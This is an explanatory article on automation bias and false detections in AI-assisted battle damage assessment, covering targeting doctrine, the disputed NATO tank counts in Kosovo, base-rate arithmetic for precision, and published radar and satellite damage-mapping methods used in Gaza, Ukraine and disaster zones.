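# Automation bias and hallucinated detections in AI-assisted battle damage assessment

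## Battle damage assessment and the errors a machine can add

Battle damage assessment (BDA) is the judgement of physical and functional damage to a target after an attack. Armed forces use it to decide whether an attack worked and whether to attack again. The practice developed alongside aerial bombing. In the First World War, staffs questioned returning aircrews and studied the few photographs they had. By the Second World War, photographic reconnaissance was widely used. Analysts today also have satellite and drone imagery, video from the weapons, intercepted signals and reports from people on the ground.

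Software now does part of battle damage assessment. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for analysing imagery with AI, also draws on damage reports. Computer vision models, which learn from labelled examples to find objects or changes in pictures, can mark the damaged buildings across a city. Multimodal models, which are large language models that also take images, answer questions about a picture. The output of both kinds sometimes includes damage or objects that are not there. The harm depends on how often this happens and whether the people reading the output notice.

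### The steps of an assessment

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) describes the American procedure in detail. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced that edition, so some specifics may have changed. Readers need a military access card to open the current joint publications online (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025).

BDA is part of combat assessment, the last of six phases in the targeting cycle. In the first five, the commander sets objectives, staff choose and rank targets, planners work out which weapons would be effective, the commander assigns forces, and units plan and carry out the attack. Combat assessment also includes a check on whether the munitions performed as predicted and a reattack recommendation, which is advice, based on the damage assessment, on whether to strike a target again. The results feed the next round of targeting.

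The assessment starts with physical damage. An analyst estimates how much of the target the blast, fragments or fire destroyed, usually at the specific point the weapon was aimed at. If the objective was one room, damage to the rest of the building may not matter. "No damage" and "destroyed" are easy to judge, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that everything between them is subjective. Buildings have three intermediate grades (light, moderate and severe), based on the percentage damaged, while armoured vehicles have only one, "damaged". The analyst adds a confidence level (confirmed, probable or possible) and has to consider whether the enemy has faked or hidden damage. A first report is due within one or two hours of the information arriving. It usually relies on one source and often covers little more than whether the weapon hit or missed.

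Analysts next assess functional damage, which means judging whether the target can still do its job and how long repairs would take. A power station with a burnt-out control room might look nearly whole from above but produce no electricity. Analysts infer functional damage from the physical damage and other intelligence, often with little evidence, and they need to know what the target normally did before the attack. The assessment goes into a second report, due in four to six hours, which draws on all available sources and may include a reattack recommendation.

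Finally, specialists combine the findings on individual targets into a daily report on the effect on the wider target system, such as an enemy's fuel supply or air defences. Because each step relies on the one before it, a mistake about damage to one roof can lead to a mistaken claim about the whole system.

Under the doctrine, BDA needs more than imagery taken after the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list a dozen kinds of source, including geospatial intelligence (intelligence drawn from imagery and other data tied to places on the earth), intercepted signals, pilots' reports and observers on the ground. A model that analyzes only photographs therefore does only one part of the first step. When no data exist for a target, analysts usually leave its entry blank or mark it unknown. They may also enter a prediction as a placeholder, based on how the weapon has performed before, and revise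 it as reports arrive, for instance that a bomb fell through cloud on the right coordinates. Such predictions are legitimate provided that everyone can distinguish them from observations.

### How many tanks did NATO hit in Kosovo?

Battle damage assessment was hard long before AI. In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. The RAND study *Disjointed War* collects several of the damage counts that followed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) gives the Serbian count.

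| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claims | 13 | 6 | 27 |

Part of the gap arises because the two official "tank" figures include self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, while *Newsweek*'s figure excludes them. A British defence minister told Parliament that NATO found 26 wrecks on the ground, 14 of them tanks and 12 self-propelled guns (Hansard, 2000). The fair comparison is therefore 26 against 93, which leaves 67 vehicles unexplained.

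NATO's team started with nearly 2,000 pilot reports and accepted a strike as successful only if at least one other source supported the pilot's account. That support could come from cockpit video, a comparison of images from before and after the strike, or an interview with a forward air controller. More than half the reports passed. *Disjointed War* describes the test as whether an aircraft had delivered its weapon on "what appeared to be a valid target". This did not establish the strike's effect, and a tank can survive a strike. The minister quoted in Hansard explained "successfully struck" as "destroyed or damaged", which is a stronger claim than the test could support.

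NATO said the Yugoslavs had taken the other vehicles away. Its team cited tracks where tanks had been dragged off, The Independent reported from the briefing in Brussels. Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that supports the US Air Force, defended the figure of 93. It pointed out that the ground survey behind the *Newsweek* story took place in July, when the sites were at least four weeks old and some were three months old, and that anything repairable would have gone by then. The survey team's deputy leader told the magazine that his job was to examine the equipment that remained, not to count successful strikes.

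The ground team, however, found no drag marks. RAND's *Disjointed War* also doubts that the Yugoslavs removed many hulks, since they had few heavy transporters, aircraft were overhead, and scrap was hardly worth the risk. It considers it more likely that many weapons missed by enough to leave a tank intact or did damage that crews could repair on the spot. Yugoslavia's own arms-control declarations listed 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 after it. These figures are consistent with the ground survey, but they are not conclusive because they cover the whole country, come from an interested party and could reflect changes unrelated to combat. The exact number remains uncertain, but 93 is better evidence of how many attacks looked successful than of how many tanks NATO put out of action.

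Deception caused some of the difficulty. A pilot who flew in the campaign, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalled searching for armour from above 10,000 feet while the number of decoys grew. According to The Independent, the Serbs built false tanks from black logs and old lorry wheels, and protected one real bridge by building a decoy 300 metres away from polyethylene sheeting, which NATO "destroyed" many times. Cloud also hid much from view, covering at least half the sky 72% of the time. After a B-52 raid at Mount Pastrik, a pilot described quite a few destroyed vehicles, but the ground team later found no wrecks or fragments.

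### What each mistake costs

A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of damage or of an object where there is none. A false report of damage leaves a working weapon in place, because the commander believes the strike succeeded and moves on. Over a campaign, such reports also inflate claims of success. In June 1999 the American defence secretary told reporters that NATO had destroyed more than a third of the armoured vehicles in Kosovo.

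Missed damage has the opposite effect. The target looks intact, somebody recommends a second strike, and aircrews take a needless risk to bomb a target that is already wrecked. By then, people may have returned to the site, including rescuers.

Identification errors enter earlier in the cycle, when software or an analyst labels a civilian object as military and it becomes a target. A false alarm at this stage can cause a strike, whereas a false alarm about damage tends to prevent one, so the same instruction to "be cautious" does not work for both tasks. BDA ought to offer a last chance to catch a mislabelled target, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff include damage to civilians and civilian objects in the assessment. But an analyst who takes the label for granted will record a ruined community centre as a successful strike on a depot.

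A log on lorry wheels produces an ordinary false alarm because it resembles a tank in the picture. A hallucinated detection is a false alarm that nothing in the image supports, produced by patterns the model learned from its training data. For example, a model might describe a collapsed roof in a photograph of an intact one because descriptions of war zones in its training data so often included collapsed roofs. The distinction matters for checking because a better photograph may expose the log, but the model could still report a collapsed roof in a better photograph of the intact one. A hallucinated detection also resembles the placeholder estimates in American doctrine, except that nobody has marked it as an estimate.

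### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a raid damages 2% of the 100,000 buildings in a city. This share of buildings that are damaged is called the base rate. A system then examines every building. Its detection rate (also called recall), the share of damaged buildings that it reports as damaged, is 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of undamaged buildings that it reports as damaged, is 5%.

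Of the 2,000 damaged buildings the system reports 1,800 and misses 200. There are 98,000 undamaged buildings, though, and 5% of those is 4,900. The analyst receives 6,700 reports, of which 1,800 are true. Precision, the share of the system's reports that are correct, is about 27%. The formula is:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Now give the same system a city where the bombing damaged 40% of the buildings.

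| | 2% damaged | 40% damaged |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| False reports | 4,900 | 3,000 |
| Damaged buildings missed | 200 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 27% | 92% |
| All buildings judged correctly | 94.9% | 93.0% |

The same system goes from producing mostly wrong reports to mostly right ones. Overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row, is a poor guide because it is slightly higher in the city where most reports are wrong. A program that answered "undamaged" every time would score 98% there. Totals can also mislead. In the heavily bombed city, the system reports 39,000 damaged buildings, close to the true total of 40,000, but 3,000 of those reports are false and it misses 4,000 damaged buildings.

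In the lightly damaged city, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 27% to 29%. Reaching 90% precision at the original detection rate would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

A second, independent check does much more. If another source with the same error rates reviews the 6,700 reports, it confirms 1,620 true ones and only 245 false ones, raising precision to 87% but missing 180 more buildings. NATO's corroboration rule in Kosovo follows this logic, but the calculation assumes that the two sources make errors independently. A pilot and his cockpit camera view the same decoy from the same aircraft, so when one is wrong, the other probably is too. Two models trained on the same pictures could similarly share errors.

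Most targets on a planned list may really have been hit, unlike most buildings in a search across a city, and this higher base rate changes which reports are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an attack damaged 900 of 1,000 targets. With the same error rates, the system reports damage at 810 of the damaged targets and 5 of the undamaged ones, so its damage reports are almost always right. It also marks 185 targets as undamaged, but 90 of those are damaged. Nearly half of the reattack recommendations based on its output would send aircraft to targets that the first attack had already damaged.

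These calculations assume that error rates are the same everywhere, but they may vary because of domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. This happens, for example, when a model trained on hurricane damage is used to assess shelling damage.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Many systems attach a confidence score to each report. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that reports given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Testers check this by comparing the two over many cases. Calibration can fail when the base rate changes. A system that learned to give its reports 92% confidence in the heavily bombed city would still give them 92% in the other city, where 27% of them are right.

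Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst may act on wrong advice, such as by accepting some of the 4,900 false reports, or may miss what the machine did not flag, such as the 200 damaged buildings that produced no report. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct advice. An analyst who has opened twenty false reports in a row and starts dismissing new reports unread will dismiss true ones as well.

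Time pressure makes careful reliance harder. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is an openly fictional account of an attack, built around technology that its makers describe as already in use. In it, an analyst uses a decision-support system, software that combines data and recommends options to a person who decides. The analyst has three minutes to review why the system has rated a man as an enemy fighter. The rating suggests that he belongs on the list, and the analyst confirms it without reviewing the remaining evidence. The story illustrates automation bias but is not evidence of how often it occurs. At three minutes each, checking the 6,700 damage reports in the example above once would take 335 hours, and American doctrine allows four to six hours for the second report on a target.

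## Radar damage maps of Gaza and Ukraine

Journalists and university researchers also use software to map war damage. They publish their methods and test results, so outsiders can see how often the software is wrong. Much of this work uses Sentinel-1, a European Space Agency radar mission whose images are free. High-resolution commercial photographs cost about $23 per square kilometre, or $13.9 million for one set covering all of Ukraine, according to *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024). Radar also works at night and through cloud, and average cloud cover exceeds 60% in many parts of Ukraine.

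The radar maps estimate damage to every building in a city, mostly for aid agencies and the press, whereas military BDA assesses what happened to one target. In both, the share of detections that are false depends partly on the base rate of damage.

### What the satellite records

Sentinel-1 carries synthetic aperture radar, which sends microwave pulses down at an angle and records the echoes. Each pixel covers about 10 metres by 10 metres of ground and stores the echo's strength, known as backscatter, and its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave returns.

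A standing house often gives a strong radar echo because its wall and the ground form a corner that bounces the pulse straight back. When the house collapses, the corner disappears and the echo weakens. When a warehouse with a large flat roof collapses, the echo can strengthen, because the intact roof reflected the pulse away from the satellite like a mirror, while the rubble scatters some of it back. The echo also depends on the direction of view. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) point out in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* that one place can look very different from two orbits. In the examples in their supplement, the echo sometimes rose after destruction, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed.

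Phase offers another way to detect damage. Coherence measures how similar two radar images of the same place are, using both strength and phase. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, calculate it for images taken 12 days apart:

γ = |Σ S₁S₂*| / √(Σ|S₁|² × Σ|S₂|²)

S₁ and S₂ are complex numbers that represent the strength and phase of a pixel's echo on the two dates. The asterisk reverses the sign of the second phase, so the phase of each product is the difference between the two phases. The sums run over a small window of neighbouring pixels. If nothing has moved, the phase difference is about the same across the window, the products reinforce each other, and coherence is close to 1. If a building has collapsed, its surfaces have moved by different amounts, the products largely cancel, and coherence falls towards 0.

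The radar's wavelength is only 5.6 centimetres, so coherence responds to very small movements. Ballinger considers this a weakness in a war zone and cites a NASA handbook, which warns that coherence methods tend to overestimate change. Averaging over a window also loses detail. The coherence data in *‘Nowhere and no one is safe’*, a study of damage to Gaza's civilian infrastructure, have pixels 40 metres wide, and 98% of the buildings in Ballinger's test are smaller than that. However, one referee in the *Peer Review File* for the Dietrich paper thought coherence was probably more accurate than backscatter. Backscatter is also more convenient, because Google Earth Engine, the cloud service on which Ballinger and the Dietrich team built their tools, does not supply the Sentinel-1 phase data that coherence requires.

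### The Pixel-Wise T-Test

Ollie Ballinger, of University College London, developed the Pixel-Wise T-Test to distinguish damage from normal variation in a radar signal. It needs no training examples. The user chooses a date, such as the start of a war, and the software collects images from before and after it. The "before" series has about 30 images and covers a full year, so that it includes snow and other seasonal changes. The "after" series has about five images and covers two months. A shorter period would contain too few images for the statistics, and a longer one would allow more damage to accumulate during the measurement.

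For each pixel, the software calculates the mean backscatter (m) and the standard deviation (s) in each series of n images. It then computes:

t = (m_after − m_before) / √(s_before²/n_before + s_after²/n_after)

The t statistic divides the change in a pixel's average echo by the noise. Suppose the echo averages 10 units before the war and 7 after, with a standard deviation of 1 in both periods. With 30 images before and five after, t is −6.2. At an airport, where aircraft and vehicles come and go, the standard deviation might be 3, and the same drop would give a t of only −2.1. A pixel in a busy place therefore has to change more to be classified as damaged.

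The satellite passes over in two directions and records two polarisations (orientations of the returning wave), so each pixel has four t-values. The software ignores their signs, since destruction can raise or lower the echo. In an earlier version, Ballinger and Donchyts's *Pixel-Wise T-Test* averaged the four values. The 2024 version keeps the largest. This helps detect a collapse visible from only one direction, but it also means that noise in any one of the four values can produce a high result.

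Finally, the software lays building outlines from Microsoft over the map, averages the pixel values inside each outline and marks the building as damaged if the average exceeds a threshold. Ballinger says the user can set the threshold at a conventional level of statistical significance, such as 99%, or at the value that best reproduces damage people have already marked by hand. For Ukraine the best-fitting value was 1.63, whereas a 99% test on a single pixel would require more than 2.5. Because the 1.63 threshold was chosen to match past labels, it does not directly measure confidence. Even a highly significant result would show only that the radar echo had changed.

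### How often the test was right

Ballinger compared the results with damage that analysts at UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, had marked by hand on high-resolution photographs. His dataset has 633,199 building outlines in 12 places, one of which is the whole Gaza Strip. With the same threshold everywhere, precision was 40% and the detection rate was 73%. Both figures give more weight to larger buildings.

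The table shows six of the places, with a threshold chosen separately for each. The last column comes from a second test, in which Ballinger sampled equal numbers of damaged and undamaged buildings.

| Place | Buildings damaged | Precision | Detection rate | Precision, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa | 45% | 64% | 91% | 69% |
| Gaza | 34% | 53% | 82% | 67% |
| Mariupol | 31% | 59% | 86% | 71% |
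| Mosul | 12% | 39% | 46% | 66% |
| Chernihiv | 3% | 46% | 55% | 88% |
| Kharkiv | 0.9% | 25% | 32% | 84% |

In Kharkiv, the reliability of the test's damage reports depended heavily on the base rate. In the balanced sample, 84% of the reports were correct. Only 25% were correct in the city itself, where fewer than 1% of buildings were damaged, and the test still missed two thirds of the damage.

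The scores are somewhat inflated because Ballinger chose each city's threshold using the same labels he then used for scoring. Somebody mapping a new war would have no such labels at first. But some of the false alarms may be real damage. UNOSAT's analysts work from overhead images and can miss a hole in a wall, which side-looking radar may detect. The "after" series also starts on the date of the UNOSAT assessment, so if the test correctly flags a building hit in the following two months, it counts as a false alarm.

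Most of the false alarms are close to real damage. The median distance from a false alarm to the nearest damaged building is 31 metres, compared with 175 metres for buildings that the test correctly left unmarked. Blurring between pixels, scattered rubble and burnt vegetation probably explain part of this. Ballinger argues that such errors do little harm because the map still shows the right part of town. That is reasonable for someone deciding where to send a survey team, but not for someone checking a particular house, because a damaged building 31 metres away often belongs to a neighbour.

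Ballinger has since published the method in a journal and expanded the dataset. The package page for the software, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, now lists results for 873,072 building outlines in 23 places, with an overall precision of 48.0% and a detection rate of 73.8%. Precision in Gaza rose from 53% to 70%, but the higher share of damaged buildings in the new labels would alone raise precision. Those labels date from May 2024, by which time UNOSAT had marked 57% of the buildings as damaged.

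The additions include some lightly damaged Ukrainian cities, where the test did very badly. In Sumy, where 0.08% of buildings were damaged (about 23 out of 28,265), precision and the detection rate were both about 4%, although overall accuracy was 99.5%. In Bucha, precision was 98% even though only 1.6% of buildings were damaged, so a low base rate does not fully explain the poor results elsewhere.

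In *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*, Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026) independently reran the test in seven Ukrainian cities and got weaker results. Their average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.657, while the package page's figures for the same cities average 0.78. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building scores higher than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The team describes its version as conservative and did not resolve the difference. One possible reason is that it kept only one orbit per city where it could, which discarded views that might have shown a collapse.

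### A model trained on damage in Ukraine

Dietrich and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich and the International Committee of the Red Cross, used the same free radar images but trained a model to recognise damage. Their examples came from 10,934 points in Ukraine that UNOSAT had marked as destroyed or severely damaged. They trained the model on the four areas with the most points, including Mariupol, and kept the other fourteen for testing.

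For each point, the model compares a reference year, February 2020 to February 2021, with a later three-month period. It uses seven backscatter statistics, such as the mean, maximum and skewness, for each period and polarisation. A training example counted as undamaged if the three months fell before the invasion, and as damaged if they fell after UNOSAT's photograph. The model is a random forest of 50 decision trees, whose combined outputs give each pixel a score between 0 and 1. The software averages the scores from different orbits, then averages the results over each building outline, giving more weight to pixels that lie mostly inside it.

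The team also ran Ballinger's test on its own test points, with the threshold of 1.63.

| Method | Precision | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Wise T-Test, threshold 1.63 | 61.9% | 76.3% | 24.9% |
| Dietrich model, threshold 0.5 | 67.1% | 84.6% | 22.0% |
| Dietrich model, threshold 0.655 | 90.3% | 46.5% | 2.7% |

The trained model did better at its ordinary threshold. The comparison was not obviously biased against Ballinger, since 61% of the test set came from Chernihiv and Kharkiv, two cities he had used to set his threshold. But the trained model's developers also designed the comparison, and they used the same definition of "undamaged" as in the model's training.

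Dietrich and colleagues chose the stricter threshold of 0.655 to reach 90% precision, though it misses more than half the damage. They measured that precision on a test set in which roughly 35% of the cases were damaged, judging by the published rates. If the error rates were the same in a place where 2.7% of buildings were damaged, precision would be about 32%, according to the formula from the previous section.

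The team estimates that 2.7% of the buildings in Ukraine large enough to assess were probably damaged in the first two years of the war, or more than 400,000 out of about 15 million. By coincidence, the false alarm rate in the test was also 2.7%. If that rate held for every building, the map would show about 400,000 damaged buildings even if Ukraine had been at peace.

The rate does not apply directly to the national map. That map averages over whole buildings and excludes any that already looked damaged before the invasion, which should remove some errors. It also counts a building as damaged if the score passes the threshold in any of eight periods, which should add some. The mapped damage follows the front line, which random errors would not do. Around Bakhmut, the map marks 42.6% of buildings as damaged, so a few percentage points of false alarms would make little difference there, but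 in a quiet region they could account for nearly all the mapped damage.

The paper's supplement suggests that this happened. After a referee objected that the results differed drastically from the World Bank's, Dietrich and colleagues compared the two by region. They matched fairly well near the fighting, but the model found considerably more damage than the World Bank in regions far from the front. Most changes there seem to come from construction and other peacetime activity, which the model cannot distinguish from war damage.

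The building outlines also cause errors. The database lists some shipping containers in Odesa, boats in Zaporizhzhia and aircraft at Hostomel as buildings. When one of these moves, the radar signal can change much as it would after a strike. The database also lacks a shopping mall near Chernihiv, so the final count would miss any damage there even if the radar showed it clearly.

### Detecting destruction from one new image

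Both methods need several images taken after an attack. Racek and colleagues in Munich use coherence to look for destruction as soon as the first new image arrives, normally within 12 days. Their method needs as few as eight earlier images and no labelled examples.

Their software calculates the coherence between each image and the next, and then how much that coherence has changed since the previous pair. It fits a smooth trend to these changes for each pixel, using medians so that one sudden drop does not pull the trend down. It also estimates how much the pixel normally varies. If coherence drops well below the trend, the software calculates a p-value, the probability that ordinary variation would produce a drop at least that large. It then combines the p-values of all the pixels in a building.

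Gaza has 172,916 buildings in the team's dataset. If the building-level p-values behaved as intended, a threshold of 1% would flag about 1,700 of them every 12 days in peacetime, so a p-value of 1% does not mean that a building is 99% likely to be in ruins. The team used stricter thresholds, set with the help of labelled buildings from earlier cases. Before the war, the software wrongly marked an average of 0.021% of Gaza's buildings, or about 36, in each 12-day period.

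The first trial used the August 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour. The software found all but one of the 22 labelled buildings, with a precision of 86%, but these were large harbour buildings, which are easier to detect. With the same threshold, it detected only 43% of 93 labelled buildings in central Mariupol, with a precision of 80%. A threshold fitted to Mariupol raised detection to 62% and lowered precision to 69%. In Gaza the software tracked the progress of the war but undercounted destroyed buildings. By late March 2024 it had marked 10.7% of buildings as destroyed, while UNOSAT's figure for 1 April was 15.4%.

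### Tents that looked like damage

Corey Scher, then a doctoral student at the City University of New York, and Jamon Van Den Hoek, a geographer at Oregon State University, produced some of the most widely published damage maps of Gaza, which the BBC, The New York Times and the Financial Times used. The two researchers look for places where coherence was stable for years and then dropped. Van Den Hoek described the signal as a "sharp, sudden, and sustained drop in stability" in *GIJN's Mapping Conflict*, an interview by the Global Investigative Journalism Network roughly five months into the war.

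Some of the drops came from tent camps that people fleeing their homes had set up in places the radar had previously recorded as stable, and the software reported them as damage. Van Den Hoek said that to the sensor the camps were "just a bunch of new structures". He and Scher learned the cause from reporting on the ground and realised that they had to take the camps into account. They did not say how many buildings the false alarms affected.

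The software correctly detected a change on the ground but got its cause wrong, so these errors were not hallucinated detections. Their pattern matters more than the label. Snow might affect a whole region, but tents go up where displaced people gather, so an uncorrected map would tend to show false destruction in the places where people had gone for shelter. An aid agency could then draw the wrong conclusion about where people were living. Running the same radar method again would probably not have fixed the errors, because the tents were still there. Correcting them required someone who knew about the camps.

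The researchers had no access to Gaza. They compared each map with the UN's, with damaged sites that journalists had located, and with reports of where the fighting was. When they changed the method, they recalculated the whole series so that the change would not appear as a rise in damage.

Snow, floods and growing or dying plants also cause false alarms by lowering coherence. Water and snow change backscatter too, which is the strength of the radar signal a surface reflects. The Dietrich model marked farmland near Chernihiv as damaged, and the team relies on building outlines to remove such areas. A full year of earlier images helps account for seasonal changes, but not for a sudden snowfall just after an attack.

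Repairs are a difficult source of false detections because they tend to follow real damage. In Beirut, Racek and colleagues' software wrongly marked about nine buildings as damaged per period before the explosion and about 13 per period afterwards. The team attributes at least part of the increase to rebuilding, though the counts varied so much between periods that the increase is weak evidence on its own. Without a date for the original damage, a user could mistake a new roof for damage from another attack.

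### A whole city or a single building

Researchers have already applied these methods to another war. In April 2026, Van Den Hoek's laboratory, Conflict Ecology, announced on its *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) a coherence-based assessment of Iran and Lebanon from 28 February to their ceasefires. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduced a version of Ballinger's test for Iran and the Gulf, called the "Iran Conflict Damage Proxy Map". The map is a proxy because it shows changes in a radar signal, from which the reader infers damage.

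Inferring damage from radar is safest over large areas. When Ballinger divided the cities he studied into squares 500 metres wide and asked only whether each contained at least one damaged building, precision rose to 78% and the detection rate to 80%. Maps at this scale can show which districts suffered most and how destruction spread over time. An agency can also use them to decide where to buy detailed photographs or send surveyors.

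Citywide totals need more care because false alarms and missed buildings only partly cancel out. The ratio of reported to actual damaged buildings equals the detection rate divided by precision. Ballinger's original Gaza results had a detection rate of 82% and a precision of 53%, so the raw total would be about 55% too high, measured by building area. At the stricter threshold, the Dietrich model would report only about half the true number in its test set. A hand-checked sample from the same city can correct such totals, but using a threshold from another war may not correct them.

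The maps' developers advise against relying on them for a single building. Dietrich and colleagues write that their method "cannot confirm damage to an individual building". Racek and colleagues do not recommend theirs for finding a few destroyed buildings among many intact ones, which is close to the situation after a limited air raid, when a commander might most want a quick answer. The sensor's resolution is part of the problem, since 26% of the buildings in Ballinger's original dataset are smaller than one pixel. The maps also do not address functional damage.

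The maps also cannot establish who caused the damage. An air strike and a demolition by ground troops can reduce a house to the same rubble, and both happened in Gaza. The date of the change may rule out some explanations, but with an image only every 12 days, several often remain. A commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), which applied Ballinger's test to Iran, cautions that the results are meaningful only when combined with political and military knowledge of the area. To attribute a strike, investigators need other evidence, such as weapon fragments, video or witnesses.

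## Damage classifiers trained on aerial and satellite photographs

The pixels in the radar maps are about 10 metres wide. Satellite photographs can have pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres and drone photographs 2 to 5 centimetres, fine enough to show a hole in a roof. Researchers have trained many classifiers to grade building damage in such photographs, mostly using images taken after hurricanes, earthquakes, fires and floods. Their usefulness in war depends on how accurate they remain when grading war damage.

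### How a classifier grades a building

Most of these classifiers work in two stages. First, a neural network outlines each building in a photograph taken before the disaster, because a collapsed building may have no outline left. A second network then compares the photographs from before and after the disaster inside each outline, usually with a margin of surrounding ground, and gives each damage grade a score. The scores add up to 1, so a building might get 0.10 for intact, 0.25 for damaged and 0.65 for destroyed. The software reports the grade with the highest score, or reports damage whenever the damage score passes a threshold. Simpler designs grade every pixel in one step, without outlining the buildings first.

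The networks learn from buildings that people have graded for damage. They can use any feature that tends to accompany a grade, including features outside the building. If most ruined houses in the training pictures stood among other ruins, rubble next door may raise the damage score of an intact house. This error is close to a hallucinated detection, because the score is based on surroundings typical of damage when the house itself shows none.

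Human labels can also be based on a building's surroundings. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that annotators may mark a building "possibly damaged" because there is debris nearby or a neighbouring building is damaged. To test whether classifiers rely on surroundings, one research group built a dataset, xFBD, by pasting single damaged buildings into otherwise intact scenes. A classifier that relied on the surroundings would miss the damaged buildings.

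### xBD and BRIGHT

xBD, released in 2019, was for years the standard training set. Cioppa and colleagues count 850,736 buildings in its satellite photographs of 19 disasters between 2011 and 2019. Annotators outlined each building by hand and graded it as no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. A public competition, xView2, made xBD the usual benchmark for new models.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) published a successor, *BRIGHT*, with 384,596 buildings from 14 events. One is the war in Ukraine in 2022, and two are accidental explosions, in Beirut and in Bata, Equatorial Guinea. BRIGHT pairs a photograph from before each event with a detailed radar image from afterwards, because smoke or cloud often hides the ground. Using radar instead of a second photograph lowers accuracy somewhat. On five events that also had good photographs from afterwards, one of the stronger models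 scored 69.8% with photographs, 65.6% with radar and 70.8% with both.

Those percentages are mean intersection-over-union scores. For each class, the software divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human labels assign to that class by the number that at least one of them does. It then averages the results for the four classes: background, intact, damaged and destroyed.

Accuracy varied widely between events, even though the models had trained on other images from the same events. ChangeMamba, the model with the best overall score, reached 65% on the La Palma volcanic eruption, 47% on Ukraine and 40% on the Bata explosion. Partial damage was often the hardest to recognise. Averaged over seven models, the score for "destroyed" was above 70% in wildfires and eruptions, but the score for "damaged" was below 20% in wildfires and about 5% in eruptions.

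Some of the successes probably depended on the buildings' surroundings. Chen and colleagues mapped one network's responses to images of Goma, in Congo, taken after an eruption, and found strong responses across the ground that lava had covered. Lava is a good clue to destruction at Goma, but it can't help a model assess a bombed city. In floods and hurricanes, the models graded partial damage fairly well, apparently because the radar images showed water around the houses.

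### F1 and what it leaves out

Most papers in this field report an F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A low detection rate or low precision pulls down the F1 score. The imaginary system from the first section has a detection rate of 90% and a precision of 27% in the lightly damaged city, so its F1 for "damaged" is 0.41.

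F1 can also be calculated for "undamaged" by treating undamaged buildings as the class to detect. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools all the buildings before calculating a single score. When each building gets exactly one grade and every grade is included, micro F1 equals overall accuracy.

| Same system, two cities | 2% damaged | 40% damaged |
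|---|---|---|
| F1 for "damaged" | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| F1 for "undamaged" | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Micro F1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A paper could therefore report almost any score from 0.41 to 0.97 for this system. Cioppa and colleagues argue that the field's reliance on a single score is unsound for reasons like this. F1 does not count the buildings that a system correctly leaves unmarked, it changes when the researcher swaps which class is "positive", and comparisons between methods can become unreliable when the base rate changes. Competitions built around one score also tend to produce similar models with nearly equal results.

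A more serious objection is that some studies take their training and test buildings from the same town, which overstates how well a classifier would work elsewhere. Cioppa and colleagues know of no reliable way to predict how a method will rank on a new dataset. They cite a contest on detecting illegal waste dumps in which all the entries did acceptably on the test set, but none achieved a better F1 score than random guessing on the final challenge set.

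They recommend using several scores, chosen to suit the user's purpose. In battle damage assessment, a single score can be misleading. In the first section's example of 1,000 planned targets, the system has an F1 score of 0.94 for "damaged", yet nearly half of the reattack recommendations based on its output would be mistaken.

### Results from drones in the field

In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) tested eight models on drone photographs of 4,092 buildings from four disasters, after training them on six others. The best model reached a macro F1 of 0.554 over five classes, while random guessing scored 0.175. The test was hard, because macro F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones and the disasters were new to the models, but 0.554 is still far too low to accept the models' classifications unchecked.

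The team used that model after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and it graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Its building outlines came from existing maps and often did not line up with the photographs. Misalignment reduced performance by at least 39.1%, so staff had to shift the outlines by hand. They also inspected every result before passing it to emergency managers.

When the team trained 91 disaster practitioners to use the system, the practitioners asked only one question about how accurate the model had been in tests. They mostly wanted to know whether its output would fit their existing procedures.

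*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 exercise in Florida and Missouri that used a later version of the system. There had been no disaster, and a manual check found damage to only 31 of 320 buildings. The classifier's micro F1 was 0.834, which the team calls acceptable. If the other 289 buildings were all in the "no damage" class, a program that labeled every building "no damage" would have scored 0.903. The exercise showed that the classifier ran quickly and had no obvious trouble with Missouri's terrain, but it could not show that the classifier was good at finding damage.

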